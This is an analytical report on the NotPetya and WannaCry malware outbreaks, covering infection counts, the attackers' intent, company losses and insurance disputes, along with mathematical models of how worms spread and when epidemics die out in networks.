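Most of the infected machines were in Ukraine, according to every published estimate. Microsoft put the share at more than 70 percent, Idaho National Laboratory and Maschmeyer at 75 percent, and Minárik at 80 percent. The sources disagree much more about the total number of infected machines.

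Microsoft first reported that more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine had encountered the malware and that it had seen infections in 64 other countries. It later put the worldwide total at fewer than 20,000 machines, according to Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak*. Maschmeyer cites an estimate of 500,000 for Ukraine alone, which he attributes in a footnote to one anonymous expert at a Ukrainian security company. The expert based it on what he had seen while helping several large businesses recover.

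Microsoft's total must understate the number of infections, since Maersk alone lost about 52,500 laptops and servers. Microsoft counted machines that reported to it through its own security software, so it would have missed many companies that used other products, and perhaps also machines that stopped working before they could report.

Maersk's losses also allow a rough check on the larger figure. Nearly all of its machines were outside Ukraine. If 25 percent of infected machines were outside Ukraine, and Maersk had 52,500 of them, the worldwide total was at least 52,500 ÷ 0.25 = 210,000, including 157,500 in Ukraine. If Ukraine's share was 80 percent instead of 75, the minimum rises to 262,500 worldwide and 210,000 in Ukraine. Other multinationals lost machines too, so the real numbers would be higher. Half a million infected machines in Ukraine would mean an average of 250 at each of the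 roughly 2,000 companies that the Ukrainian police confirmed as victims. That is high for a country of mostly small businesses, but possible if the list included large banks and state companies.

This calculation depends on the percentages being correct, but they may come from the same kind of incomplete reports as Microsoft's total. If security companies missed most of Maersk's machines, they also overestimated Ukraine's share. Either NotPetya infected at least ten times as many machines as Microsoft counted, or substantially less than three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine, or both.

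### Did the attackers mean to hit foreign companies?

Almost everyone who has studied NotPetya agrees that Ukraine was its main target. They disagree about whether the attackers hit foreign victims by accident, knew they would probably hit them and went ahead anyway, or wanted to hit them as a warning to others.

ESET took the first view soon after the attack. In a passage that Maschmeyer quotes, its researchers concluded that the attackers had "underestimated the malware's spreading capabilities" and that it then went out of control. Maschmeyer fits this into a broader theory that a secret cyber operation can gain speed or do more damage only by giving up some control. By his reckoning, the group spent 31 months preparing its 2016 attack on Kyiv's power grid, which caused a 75-minute blackout. It prepared NotPetya in six months and did far more damage, but could not predict where the malware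 would go.

Some of Maschmeyer's evidence does not support his claim that the attackers lost control of NotPetya. He cites ESET's remark about an update that the attackers had not expected, but ESET was explaining why the XData attack in May had failed. He also points to Bad Rabbit, malware that the same group released that October. Its encryption was reversible, and it hit only about 200 targets. Maschmeyer says that Bad Rabbit did not spread by itself, but Microsoft found that it did, using a built-in list of usernames and passwords. The smaller scale and reversible encryption suggest that the group wanted a more limited result than NotPetya's. But it could have wanted this either because NotPetya's spread had surprised it or because it had expected the spread and disliked the consequences.

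NotPetya's design is better evidence that the attack was aimed at Ukraine. It started with a Ukrainian tax program and had no means of searching the internet for targets, and an attacker who wanted to hit the whole world would not have made those choices. According to Channel Post MEA, Microsoft thought the malware's limited reach was deliberate, because it had only a short time to spread before the machine restarted. Halstead and Righetti likewise write that its designers meant to limit the damage to Ukraine.

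The code that Microsoft described did not check which country a machine was in or who owned it. Its time limit was too long to protect a company like Maersk, where the malware needed seven minutes to spread and the shortest delay before a restart was ten. The code also retrieved a list of every subnet in the organisation from a central server, which is useful only for spreading beyond the office where the infection started. People who understood company networks well enough to write this are unlikely to have expected the malware to stay within Ukraine.

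The idea that the attackers wanted to warn foreign companies that Ukraine was a dangerous place to invest has some support from Talos, which judged that the targets were Ukraine and the organisations that chose to do business there. Powell had a similar impression, saying that NotPetya had hit every company doing business in Ukraine at the time, according to OODA Loop's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*. This must be an exaggeration, since one Ukrainian business in five did not use M.E.Doc.

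The list of victims doesn't show whether the attack was meant as a message, because an attack through M.E.Doc would have hit the same foreign offices either way. Maschmeyer objects that observers have read several different messages into NotPetya, and that a signal this unclear is a poor one. The attackers had also disguised it as ordinary crime, Russia denied any part in it, and the victims included Russia's own state oil company, Rosneft. Intimidation can work even if nobody claims responsibility, and some companies may well have taken the attack as a warning. But supporters of this theory have shown only that such a message would have been useful to Russia, which doesn't establish that Russia meant to send one.

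The spread to foreign companies is less likely to have been a pure accident because the attackers could tell which organisations used each copy of M.E.Doc. With each request, the backdoor sent them those organisations' EDRPOU numbers, and they could send a different reply to each. They could have withheld NotPetya from the Ukrainian subsidiaries of foreign companies, or from Russian-owned ones, or they could have singled out foreign companies for punishment. Maersk was not left out, but investigators cannot tell whether the attackers made any selection at all, because somebody wiped the server that sent out the malware later that same evening.

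The attackers could not have learned from a number alone how a subsidiary's network connected to its parent company's. But the backdoor let them run any command on the machine, so they could have investigated before the attack, and they either did not or went ahead regardless of what they found.

Talos pointed out that by using the backdoor so openly, the attackers also lost a way into 80 percent of Ukrainian businesses. It inferred, with moderate confidence, that they already had a replacement or could easily get one, but emptywheel's *Nyetya Sanctions and Taxes* (2017) calls this a logical jump. Either way, giving up such valuable access for one day of destruction makes most sense if they wanted to damage as much of the Ukrainian economy as possible, including the subsidiaries of foreign companies. The attackers probably did not know that a single server in Ukraine could disable the world's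 largest container shipping company, but they released NotPetya even though they had the means to find out which foreign companies they were about to infect.

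## How much damage did the two worms do, and who bore it?

Eight large companies outside Ukraine reported losing about $1.8 billion between them to NotPetya. Their customers probably lost money too. The usual estimate for the whole attack is $10 billion. WannaCry may have cost between $1 billion and $4 billion, but that range is little better than an informed guess.

### What companies reported

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about events that materially affect their business, so the best evidence on losses comes from annual reports and results. NotPetya disrupted manufacturing, research and sales at the drug maker Merck. According to Merck's *2017 Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US financial regulator, the company lost about $260 million in sales that year because it could not fill some orders. It also recorded about $285 million in repairs and extra manufacturing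 costs, after deducting $45 million in insurance payments. It expected the backlog to reduce sales by another $200 million in 2018. Before insurance, these lost sales and costs total about $790 million.

FedEx suffered its loss at TNT Express, which it had bought in 2016. The delivery company used the tampered tax software in Ukraine. Twenty days after the attack, FedEx (2017) reported that every TNT depot was open, but staff were still doing much of the work by hand and the company might never recover some of the data. A year later, FedEx (2018) estimated the loss at $400 million, mostly from TNT carrying fewer shipments. By then, it had recovered the critical data.

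Saint-Gobain (2017) reported that NotPetya reduced its sales in the first half of the year by about €220 million and its operating income, or profit before interest and tax, by €65 million. The half-year ended on 30 June, so the company lost that much in four days. Profit fell by less than sales because a company that misses a sale usually keeps the goods or saves the cost of making them. Damage totals based on lost sales can therefore be several times higher than those based on lost profits. According to Saint-Gobain's *2017 Results and Outlook* (2018), the attack hit most of the company's systems but had a limited effect on production and customers.

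The food company Mondelez seems to have recovered somewhere around a third of its lost sales by December 2017. It first estimated its lost sales and extra costs at just over $150 million, and said the attack had taken 2.3 percentage points off its second-quarter sales (Food Business News, 2017). Over the full year, the attack reduced revenue growth by only about 0.4 points (FDBusiness' *Mondelēz International Delivers Margin Expansion*). If the four quarters were about equal in size, a permanent loss of 2.3 percent of one quarter's sales would have taken nearly 0.6 points off the year.

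*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study of how the damage spread through supply chains, lists losses for eight companies, drawn from regulatory filings and news reports. The table combines these figures with the companies' own.

| Company | Loss | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck | $790 million | Lost sales and costs in 2017, before insurance, and lost sales expected in 2018 | Merck |
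| FedEx (TNT Express) | $400 million | Lost revenue and repairs | FedEx |
| Maersk | $300 million | Lost revenue, repairs and other exceptional costs | Crosignani and colleagues |
| Mondelez | $180 million | $84 million for investigation and repairs, plus lost sales | Crosignani and colleagues |
| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | $117 million | Losses equal to 1 percent of annual sales | Crosignani and colleagues |
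| Nuance (dictation software) | $92 million | $68 million in lost revenue and $24 million for repairs | Crosignani and colleagues |
| Saint-Gobain | €65 million | Operating income lost by 30 June 2017 | Saint-Gobain |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43 million | Delayed sales, outside experts and use of other factories | Crosignani and colleagues |
| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | Costs before insurance | Crosignani and colleagues |

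Even a single company's loss depends on what one counts. Crosignani and colleagues put Merck's loss at $670 million, which matches its lost sales and net costs for 2017 plus $125 million for vaccine doses it had borrowed from a government stockpile. The $125 million in sales was largely delayed rather than lost, because Merck would record the sales again as it replaced the doses. The $670 million also excludes the $200 million that Merck expected to lose in 2018.

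These were large sums, but the companies could absorb them. Merck's lost sales in 2017 came to less than 1 percent of its $40.1 billion revenue. Mondelēz International's earnings per share rose by 82 percent that year, although mainly for unrelated reasons. WPP had never fully integrated its systems, which would usually look like a weakness, but this kept its losses relatively small.

### Where the $10 billion figure comes from

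In February 2018 the White House press secretary, Sarah Sanders, called NotPetya "the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history", according to Fortune (2018). The official statement gave the damage only as billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti traced the more precise figure of $10 billion to a Wired article that Andy Greenberg published later that year. Greenberg's source was Bossert, the former homeland security adviser.

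Nobody has published the calculation behind the $10 billion estimate. Bossert could have seen intelligence and private reports from companies, so he may have had good grounds for it. But outsiders cannot tell whether it counts lost sales or lost profits, or whether it includes Ukraine or the victims' customers. The companies in the table lost about $2 billion, so if the total is right, others lost about $8 billion.

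Halstead and Righetti searched the academic literature and found only one estimate of NotPetya's cost that had a published method, by Crosignani and colleagues.

### Losses among the victims' customers

Crosignani and colleagues, economists at the US Federal Reserve, studied companies that NotPetya never infected but that did business with its victims. They used a database of nearly a million business relationships to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight infected companies. They compared each one with companies of similar size in the same industry and country that had no such connection.

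They illustrate the method with two American manufacturers of medical equipment. One ships with Maersk, and the other with Evergreen Marine, which NotPetya did not infect. If the first manufacturer's profits fall after June 2017 and the second's do not, the attack on Maersk is a likely reason. Economists call this difference-in-differences because it compares the change in one group with the change in another. For example, if the affected customers' profits fall from 6 to 5 percent of their assets and the others' fall from 6 to 5.8 percent, the estimated effect is a drop of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 percentage points.

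The economists applied this to 15,781 companies from 2014 to 2018 with the equation

*Y* = *α* + *β*(*Post* × *Affected*) + *ξ* + *η* + *ε*

Here *Y* is a company's operating profit divided by its assets, and *α* is a constant. *Post* is 1 in 2017 and 2018 and 0 before, and *Affected* is 1 for customers of an infected company. *ξ* accounts for lasting differences between companies, *η* accounts for anything that happened to all companies of the same industry, country and size in a given year, and *ε* accounts for chance. *β* is the effect of the attack on customers.

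Studying the victims' customers, rather than the victims, helps separate the effect of the attack from the effect of bad management. A company that loses all its computers to a worm may be badly managed in other ways, so its profits might have fallen anyway. But a manufacturer that ships with Maersk has no influence over how Maersk protects its servers. The customers' profits had also followed a similar trend before the attack to those of the firms they were compared with.

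The economists estimated *β* at −1.3 percentage points. The typical company in the sample earned about 5 percent of its assets a year, so the affected customers lost about a quarter of a normal year's profit. The standard error was 0.6 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the loss of about 0.1 to 2.5 points. The data therefore support a loss, but its size is very uncertain. Four other ways of choosing the comparison companies gave estimated losses between 1.0 and 1.5 points.

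Nearly all the damage fell on customers with few alternative suppliers. Customers with one to four suppliers in the infected company's industry lost 2.9 points, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. Customers also did worse when the infected company spent heavily on research relative to its sales, a sign that its products were specialised and hard to replace. The infected companies' own suppliers had no statistically significant loss, perhaps because they could still deliver or could sell to someone else. The losses did not spread to the customers' own customers.

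The affected customers drew on their cash and borrowed more. Their long-term debt rose by about 1 percent of assets compared with similar companies. Confidential records from 37 American banks show that the share they used of their existing credit lines rose by 4.5 to 8.4 percentage points, while the lines themselves did not grow. Their banks judged them more likely to default and charged them higher interest, although they repaid as reliably as other borrowers. The affected customers did not cut jobs or investment compared with similar companies.

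Within six months, the affected customers had also started 13 to 15 percent more relationships with alternative suppliers than the comparison companies had, and in 2018 they were more likely to drop the supplier that the malware had hit. A victim such as Maersk or TNT could therefore keep losing business after its systems were working again, and its estimate of 2017 losses would not include that later business.

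### How solid is the $7.3 billion?

Crosignani and colleagues estimated that customers lost $7.3 billion, four times the $1.8 billion in losses reported by the infected companies. They described the estimate as conservative. Halstead and Righetti call the $7.3 billion lost revenue in one place, but it is lost profit.

The economists appear to have reached their published figure of $7.3 billion by applying the estimated effect, 1.3 percent of customers' assets, to customers' profits instead. Based on the study's summary statistics, the customers had combined assets of about $9.1 trillion and combined operating profits of about $560 billion a year. Applying 1.3 percent to the assets gives about $118 billion, while applying it to the profits gives $7.3 billion.

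The larger number is not believable either. It would mean that some of the world's biggest companies lost a fifth of their profits because a supplier was out of action for a few weeks, and investors would have noticed. The estimate of 1.3 points is an average that weights small and large companies equally, and the largest companies, which own most of the assets, probably had other suppliers. The study is good evidence that NotPetya hurt companies it never infected and that having several suppliers protected them, but it is weak evidence for any particular dollar total. The paper by Crosignani and colleagues later appeared in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2023.

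Halstead and Righetti raise further problems with the combined total of $9.1 billion, some of which make it too high. A parcel that TNT failed to carry may have gone with a competitor, which then gained the sale that TNT lost. Other sales were only delayed, such as the €35 million that Beiersdorf moved from the second quarter to the third. Comparing companies can inflate the estimate further. If an affected manufacturer loses $1 million in profit to a rival in the comparison group, the gap between them grows by $2 million, although the economy as a whole has lost nothing. Money spent on repairs doesn't have this problem, because no competitor gains it.

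Other omissions make the total too low. The economists excluded hospitals, government agencies, companies in Ukraine and Russia, and companies not listed on a stock exchange. They also left out Saint-Gobain and the law firm DLA Piper because the database lacked information on their customers. If unlisted companies were infected without reporting it, some of their customers may have been in the comparison group, which would make the measured effect too small.

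Ukraine's losses are the most obvious omission from the total. Its finance minister, Oleksandr Danylyuk, put them at 0.5 percent of the country's economic output, or about $560 million, which would add only about 6 percent to the total. Halstead and Righetti adjusted for missing victims and Ukraine's lower incomes and got about $17 billion, which implies that the missing losses are far larger than the minister's estimate. They do not know how far the errors in each direction cancel out, and settled on around $10 billion.

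### A second estimate for NotPetya

Halstead and Righetti also made an estimate starting from Ukraine. They divided the minister's $560 million by the 500,000 Ukrainian infections that Maschmeyer reports, which gives about $1,100 per machine. They assumed that the cost of an infection rose in proportion to a country's income per person, so a German infection would cost 17 times as much as a Ukrainian one. They then multiplied each country's cost per infection by a rough number of infections there, and got a worldwide total of $2.6 billion.

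They trust this estimate less than the other, partly because nobody can verify the minister's figure. In the same news article, the head of Ukraine's cyber police called all such calculations rather arbitrary and said investigators did not yet know exactly what the malware had done.

The result also depends heavily on Ukraine's share of the infections. With a share of 75 percent, there was one foreign infection for every three in Ukraine, so the average foreign infection must have cost about 11 times as much as a Ukrainian one for the total to reach $2.6 billion. But Maersk's losses alone suggest that either the number of infections or Ukraine's share of them is wrong. If only half the infected machines were in Ukraine and everything else stayed the same, the total would be $560 million × (1 + 11), or about $6.7 billion.

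The two methods therefore conflict less than they seem to. The damage probably cost several billion dollars and could plausibly have cost $10 billion, but nobody has evidence good enough to choose between $5 billion and $15 billion.

### WannaCry and the health service

WannaCry's cost is even less certain. Two often-cited figures, $4 billion and $8 billion, are both attributed to Cyence, a company that models cyber risk for insurers. Halstead and Righetti could not find the original source or calculation for either, so they made two estimates of their own.

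To set an upper limit on WannaCry's damage, they assumed that each infection cost no more than a NotPetya infection, which they put at about $17,000. This is reasonable, because NotPetya made whole disks unusable and WannaCry mostly encrypted files. For 230,000 infections, the limit is about $4 billion. But the $17,000 comes from dividing NotPetya's total damage by 664,000 infections, a figure that originally came from one anonymous expert. If NotPetya infected half as many machines, each infection cost twice as much, and the limit for WannaCry rises to about $8 billion.

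Their lower figure, about $1 billion, comes from scaling up losses at English hospitals, first to the whole health service and then to the world. They have little confidence in it. Treating the health service as typical of the world economy would give between $4.4 billion and $68 billion, depending on which estimate of its losses is used, but this exaggerates the total because the health service was one of the worst-hit organisations.

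Ghafur and colleagues estimated the cost to the health service at £5.9 million, and the government's Department of Health and Social Care estimated it at £92 million. Most of the gap arises because Ghafur and colleagues valued only lost care, while the department also included about £73 million for IT support, nearly all of it in the weeks after the attack, when staff were restoring data and systems.

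That leaves about £19 million for lost care, still three times what Ghafur and colleagues found. The department used a rough assumption about how much care the whole service had lost, while Ghafur's team used the records of infected hospitals, which leave out the disruption at uninfected trusts. The team's £5.9 million is the better estimate of lost treatment at infected hospitals, but £92 million is probably closer to what WannaCry cost the health service, because it includes the money spent on repairs.

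| Attack | Estimate | How it was made |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya | $10 billion | Bossert's figure, with no published calculation |
| NotPetya | $9.1 billion | Reported losses plus customers' lost profits |
| NotPetya | About $17 billion | The same, adjusted for missing victims |
| NotPetya | $2.6 billion | Ukraine's reported loss, scaled up by income |
| WannaCry | $4 billion or $8 billion | Attributed to Cyence, with no known calculation |
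| WannaCry | Up to $4 billion | NotPetya's cost per machine |
| WannaCry | About $1 billion | English hospital losses, scaled up |

### Was NotPetya really the costliest?

Sanders's claim that no cyberattack had cost more than NotPetya is hard to check, because figures for earlier worms are even less reliable. A list compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer gives $67 billion for MyDoom and $65 billion for SoBig, two worms from the early 2000s, which would make both far more costly than NotPetya. Johansmeyer warns that almost none of his sources explain their methods, and he chose the highest figures available to show that even high estimates of cyber risk were lower than many people claimed.

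Halstead and Righetti looked into where such damage estimates came from. At a single 2003 hearing in the US Congress, speakers and sources put the damage from SoBig at anywhere from $500 million to $30 billion. One website says the 1999 Melissa worm caused more than $1 billion in damage, but the worm's creator admitted to "over $80 million" in his plea agreement.

Many of the largest figures came from Mi2g, a security company that kept its model secret and could attract customers with alarming numbers. Its data imply that annual damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003. A survey of American organisations, run with the FBI, found that losses grew only 1.6-fold over the same period. Applying the survey's growth rate to Mi2g's 1999 figure gives $4 billion for 2003 instead of $120 billion. Halstead and Righetti suspect the early estimates are at least ten times too high. If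 they are right, MyDoom and SoBig cost less than $7 billion each, and NotPetya may well have been the most costly, though not by a wide margin.

### Harm that the totals miss

A loss can disappear from the accounts, as happened when Merck borrowed vaccine. In 2017 the company could not meet demand for Gardasil 9, its vaccine against a virus that causes several cancers, partly because the attack had stopped production and partly because demand was higher than expected. It borrowed doses from a stockpile that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention keeps for children.

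Merck (2017) reported that borrowing vaccine doses had reduced its third-quarter sales by about $240 million. By the end of the year, Merck had replaced some of the doses, which cut the reduction to $125 million. It planned to replace the rest in the second half of 2018, which would bring the effect on its sales close to zero. But for about a year, the United States had a smaller reserve against a vaccine shortage. No shortage seems to have followed, so the harm was an added risk to children, and nobody estimated it in dollars.

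Dollar totals also make Ukraine's losses look small. Dmytro Shymkiv, a Ukrainian official, said about 10 percent of the country's computers failed on the day of the attack, and about half of those were beyond repair. Incomes in Ukraine were 10 to 20 times lower than in the other affected countries, so the same disruption produced a much smaller dollar figure. Halstead and Righetti point out that losing a given sum also does more harm to a poor person than to a rich one. They think most of the harm to welfare may have been in Ukraine, even if most of the monetary loss was elsewhere.

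Comparing the losses with annual output supports this. If the finance minister was right, Ukraine lost 0.5 percent of a year's output. A worldwide cost of $10 billion would be about 0.012 percent of world output, roughly one-fortieth of Ukraine's proportional loss.

### Insurers and the question of war

FedEx had no insurance that covered the attack, so its shareholders bore the whole $400 million. Merck had insurance, but warned in its annual report that insurers might dispute its claims, and they did.

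Merck and Mondelez both claimed under property policies that covered damage to data and software as well as buildings. Insurers normally exclude war from such policies because a war can destroy more insured property at once than they could pay for. The exclusions in these policies also mentioned "hostile or warlike action" by a government. Some governments had blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, which gave insurers an argument for applying the exclusion. Zurich, which insured Mondelez, and several of Merck's insurers refused to pay on that ground.

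Merck sued its insurers in New Jersey over NotPetya losses that it put at $1.4 billion, well above the $790 million implied by its 2017 report. In December 2021 a judge ruled that the policies' war exclusion applied only to traditional warfare. He noted that insurers had known for years that states carried out cyberattacks but had not changed the wording. An appeals court agreed in May 2023, holding that the exclusion required some kind of military action and did not cover an attack delivered through a civilian accounting program. About $700 million was still in dispute by then. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

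Mondelez sued Zurich for $100 million in Illinois in 2018 and settled in October 2022, before the court decided whether NotPetya counted as war. Neither company disclosed the terms of its settlement, so nobody outside the cases knows how much of the loss the insurers bore.

Insurers responded by changing the wording of their policies. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share large risks, told its members that policies specifically covering cyberattacks must exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or ability to function. Each policy must also explain how the insurer and the customer will decide whether a state was responsible. The requirements took effect on 31 March 2023 for new and renewed policies.

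It is unclear how such a policy would treat another NotPetya. The insurer would have to show that the attack had significantly impaired Ukraine as a state, which it could argue if a tenth of the country's computers failed. Lloyd's also left insurers to decide whether to cover computers outside the impaired country. A company in Pennsylvania could therefore lose its cover because of the damage the same malware did in Ukraine. It might also wait a long time to learn whether it was covered, since no Western government blamed Russia for NotPetya until nearly eight months after the attack.

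## Can a worm's reach be calculated before it is released?

A worm's reach can be only partly calculated before it is released. Anyone with a copy can measure how quickly it searches for victims, and the number of computers running the software it attacks sets an upper limit on its spread. Predicting how many machines it will have infected by a certain hour is much harder, because that depends on patches, firewalls and connections that nobody can fully observe. Predicting which organisations it will hit is harder still.

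### How a randomly searching worm grows

Suppose that each infected machine tries *s* random addresses an hour, that the internet has *A* addresses, and that *V* of them belong to vulnerable machines, the ones the worm could infect if it reached them. Each attempt then has a *V*/*A* chance of finding a vulnerable machine. At the start of an outbreak, each infected machine therefore infects others at an hourly rate of

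*K* = *s* × *V*/*A*

If one address in 10,000 is vulnerable and each copy tries 10,000 addresses an hour, *K* is 1. The number of infected machines then doubles every 42 minutes, rather than every hour, because new copies start searching immediately. In general, the doubling time *D* is about 0.69/*K* hours.

This exponential growth cannot last, because more and more attempts hit machines that the worm has already infected. When *I* machines are infected, only a fraction 1 − *I*/*V* of the hits find a new victim, so the number of new infections per hour is *K* × *I* × (1 − *I*/*V*). Starting from *I*₀ infected machines, the total after *t* hours is

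*I* = *V* / (1 + (*V*/*I*₀ − 1) × 2^(−*t*/*D*))

On a graph this is an S-curve. It starts slowly, becomes steep, and flattens as *I* approaches *V*.

Stuart Staniford, a security researcher, applied this model to Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. He posted a first version, *Code-Red* (2001), the night after the outbreak, and called it "late night, hasty math". A fuller study, *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002), fitted the curve to the number of attacks reaching one organisation each hour. It found a *K* of about 1.8, meaning infections doubled every 23 minutes.

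Code Red stopped spreading at midnight, as its author had programmed it to, and started again on 1 August. *K* was then only about 0.7, and infections took 59 minutes to double. The code had not changed, so Staniford and colleagues concluded that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers in the meantime. A worm's speed therefore depends on the state of the world's computers as well as on its code, and even perfect measurements of the July outbreak would not have predicted how fast the worm spread in August.

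Small programming errors also affect a worm's reach. An earlier version of Code Red was almost identical to the later one, but it infected few machines because a mistake in its random number generator made every copy search the same sequences of addresses.

At a given growth rate, the number of vulnerable machines has little effect on how long a worm takes to spread. Shakkottai and Srikant showed in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* that the time is roughly ln *V*/*K*, where *V* is the number of vulnerable machines and *K* is the growth rate. For Code Red, with about 360,000 vulnerable servers, this gives 7 hours. A worm with 85,000 possible victims, in which each infected machine initially infects 1.5 others a minute, would need about 8 minutes, which is close to the speed of the real worm Slammer. An attacker can also skip the slow start by preparing a list of targets.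 Starting from 10,000 infected machines instead of one saves about 13 doublings, or five hours at Code Red's July speed.

### WannaCry without the kill switch

Halstead and Righetti estimated how far WannaCry might have spread if it had had no kill switch and nobody had installed the patch. They started from 230,000 infected machines, a doubling time of 1.2 hours and 400 million vulnerable computers, the number running Windows 8 or older. Assuming that infections kept doubling at this rate, they calculated 248 million infections after 12 more hours. They considered the results of this method too high, partly because real growth would follow an S-curve.

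The S-curve formula gives a lower figure from the same inputs. Twelve hours is ten doublings, and 2^10 is 1,024, so

*I* = 400 million / (1 + (400,000,000/230,000 − 1)/1,024) ≈ 148 million

The table shows what happens when the inputs change. Every row starts from 230,000 infected machines.

| Scenario | Vulnerable machines | Doubling time | Infected after 12 hours | Infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
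| Halstead and Righetti's inputs | 400 million | 1.2 hours | 148 million | 399 million |
| Slightly slower growth | 400 million | 1.5 hours | 51 million | 390 million |
| Half the machines patched | 200 million | 2.4 hours | 7 million | 108 million |
| Nine in ten patched | 40 million | 12 hours | 0.5 million | 0.9 million |

Adding 18 minutes to the doubling time reduces the number of infections at 12 hours by two-thirds. During exponential growth, a 1 percent error in the growth rate becomes an error of about 7 percent in the number of infections after ten doublings. The error shrinks once the worm starts to run out of vulnerable machines, which is why the first two rows nearly agree after a day. If nobody intervened, the worm's speed would have little effect on the final total, which would depend on the number of vulnerable machines.

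Patching half the machines halves *K*, so the doubling time doubles. Infections at 12 hours fall by about 95 percent, far more than the share of machines patched. Nearly half of the machines saved by that point are unpatched and escape because fewer infected machines are searching for them. But this protection is partly a delay, and by 24 hours the worm has infected more than half of the unpatched machines.

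The doubling time of 1.2 hours is doubtful. Halstead and Righetti also say that WannaCry infected its 230,000 machines in about seven hours. To do that from a single machine, it would have had to double every 24 minutes. With a doubling time of 1.2 hours, it would have had to start on about 4,000 machines. Growth may have already slowed by the seventh hour, or one of the figures may be wrong. If the worm had kept doubling every 24 minutes, then by the formula it would have infected nearly all 400 million machines within 12 hours.

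### Unreachable machines and defenders who react

The example also assumes that WannaCry could reach all 400 million computers from anywhere on the internet. WannaCry chose from about 3.7 billion addresses. With 400 million reachable victims, the formula for *K* implies that a doubling time of 1.2 hours would mean each copy tried only about five addresses an hour. This is unrealistic, because in laboratory tests a copy tried about 250 addresses on its local network in 20 to 35 seconds.

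If each copy instead tried one internet address a second, the same doubling time would imply only about 594,000 reachable victims, and the S-curve would flatten out near that number rather than at 400 million. The true limit was probably somewhere in between, because WannaCry also spread behind firewalls, through local networks. Early infection counts are not enough to calculate the limit, because searching quickly for a few targets produces the same initial growth as searching slowly for many.

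Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models*, found a similar problem in a more elaborate model. If the size of the population is unknown, infection data cannot determine both that size and the infection rate. They did not consider this serious for a company, which usually knows how many computers it has, but it is a central difficulty for a worm spreading across the internet.

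A worm's reach is even harder to calculate when it favours nearby addresses. Code Red II, an unrelated worm released in August 2001, chose seven out of eight targets from addresses near its own. Staniford and colleagues wrote that modelling such a worm was significantly more difficult because it requires knowing how vulnerable machines cluster.

Defenders' reactions are another unknown. Staniford's group assumed that the number of vulnerable machines stayed fixed during an outbreak, but people patch computers or disconnect them. Shakkottai and Srikant calculated how much the way patches are distributed could matter for a worm like Code Red. With a fixed set of servers handing out the patch, about 200,000 machines were infected after seven hours. If patched machines also passed the patch on to others, twice as fast as the worm could spread, infections peaked at around 1,000. Nobody had such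 a system ready in 2017, but the comparison shows that forecasting infections requires predicting what defenders will do.

### When an outbreak dies out

The calculation so far assumes that infected machines stay infected. If owners clean them fast enough, the worm can die out before it spreads widely. Suppose an infected machine infects each machine it connects to at a rate *β*, and owners clean infected machines at a rate *δ*. In a network where every machine connects to *k* others, each infected machine infects about *kβ*/*δ* others before somebody cleans it. The outbreak shrinks if that number is below 1, a dividing line called the epidemic threshold.

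Real networks are uneven, so a single value of *k* is not enough. Mathematicians describe a network by its connection matrix, a table with a row and a column for every machine, containing a 1 where two machines connect and a 0 elsewhere. Its largest eigenvalue, *λ*, measures how fast something can multiply by passing along the connections. To find *λ*, one can give each machine a number and repeatedly replace it with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. After many rounds, the numbers grow by an average factor of *λ* each time. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) defines the threshold as 1/*λ*, so an infection dies out if *β*/*δ* is below that value and can persist if it is above.

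This gives a way to measure the danger of flat company networks like Maersk's. If 1,000 machines can all connect to one another, *λ* is 999. Splitting them into ten isolated groups of 100 lowers *λ* to 99, so a worm has to be about ten times as infectious, relative to how fast machines are cleaned, to sustain itself.

A few highly connected machines, or hubs, can raise *λ* greatly. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains that *λ* cannot exceed the number of connections the best-connected machine has, so a network with a low average can have a high *λ* only if it has hubs. One network that Chernikova and colleagues examined, based on email traffic at a European research institution, has 265,214 nodes with an average of fewer than three connections each, but its *λ* is 103. If every node had exactly three connections, *λ* would be 3 and the threshold would be more than 30 times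 as high.

In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that the threshold vanishes in very large scale-free networks, so even a barely infectious virus can survive indefinitely. In these networks, the share of nodes with *k* connections falls off as *k*^(−*γ*), with *γ* typically between 2 and 3. Most nodes have few connections, but the biggest hubs gain connections without limit as the network grows.

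A virus can survive without spreading widely, however. In the physicists' main example, the share of nodes infected in the long run was approximately 2*e*^(−1/(3*r*)), where *r* is the infection rate divided by the cleaning rate. That share is about 7 percent when *r* is 0.1 and about 0.25 percent when *r* is 0.05. The physicists were trying to explain why viruses of the late 1990s lingered for months while infecting very few computers, and the result fits that pattern well.

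It fits WannaCry much less well. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani assumed that a cleaned machine could immediately catch the same virus again, but a patched one cannot. They also assumed that infection travels along existing contacts, as when people send each other infected files. WannaCry instead searched for machines at random, although its spread inside a company still depended on which machines could reach which others.

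Later work narrowed the result. A finite network cannot have unlimited hubs, so its threshold is above zero. According to *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, ordinary behaviour returns when very large hubs are rare enough (*γ* above 4). The 2007 survey *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* describes further studies in which the answer depended on how hubs connect to other nodes.

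Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, found that when the connections are fixed, the threshold can vanish even in networks that are not scale-free if machines can be reinfected, but vanishes only in scale-free networks if machines become permanently immune. *Relating Topological Determinants of Complex Networks to Their Spectral Properties* (2017) reports that 1/*λ* is a good approximation to the threshold for infections that can recur, and tests an improved estimate of *λ* on real networks.

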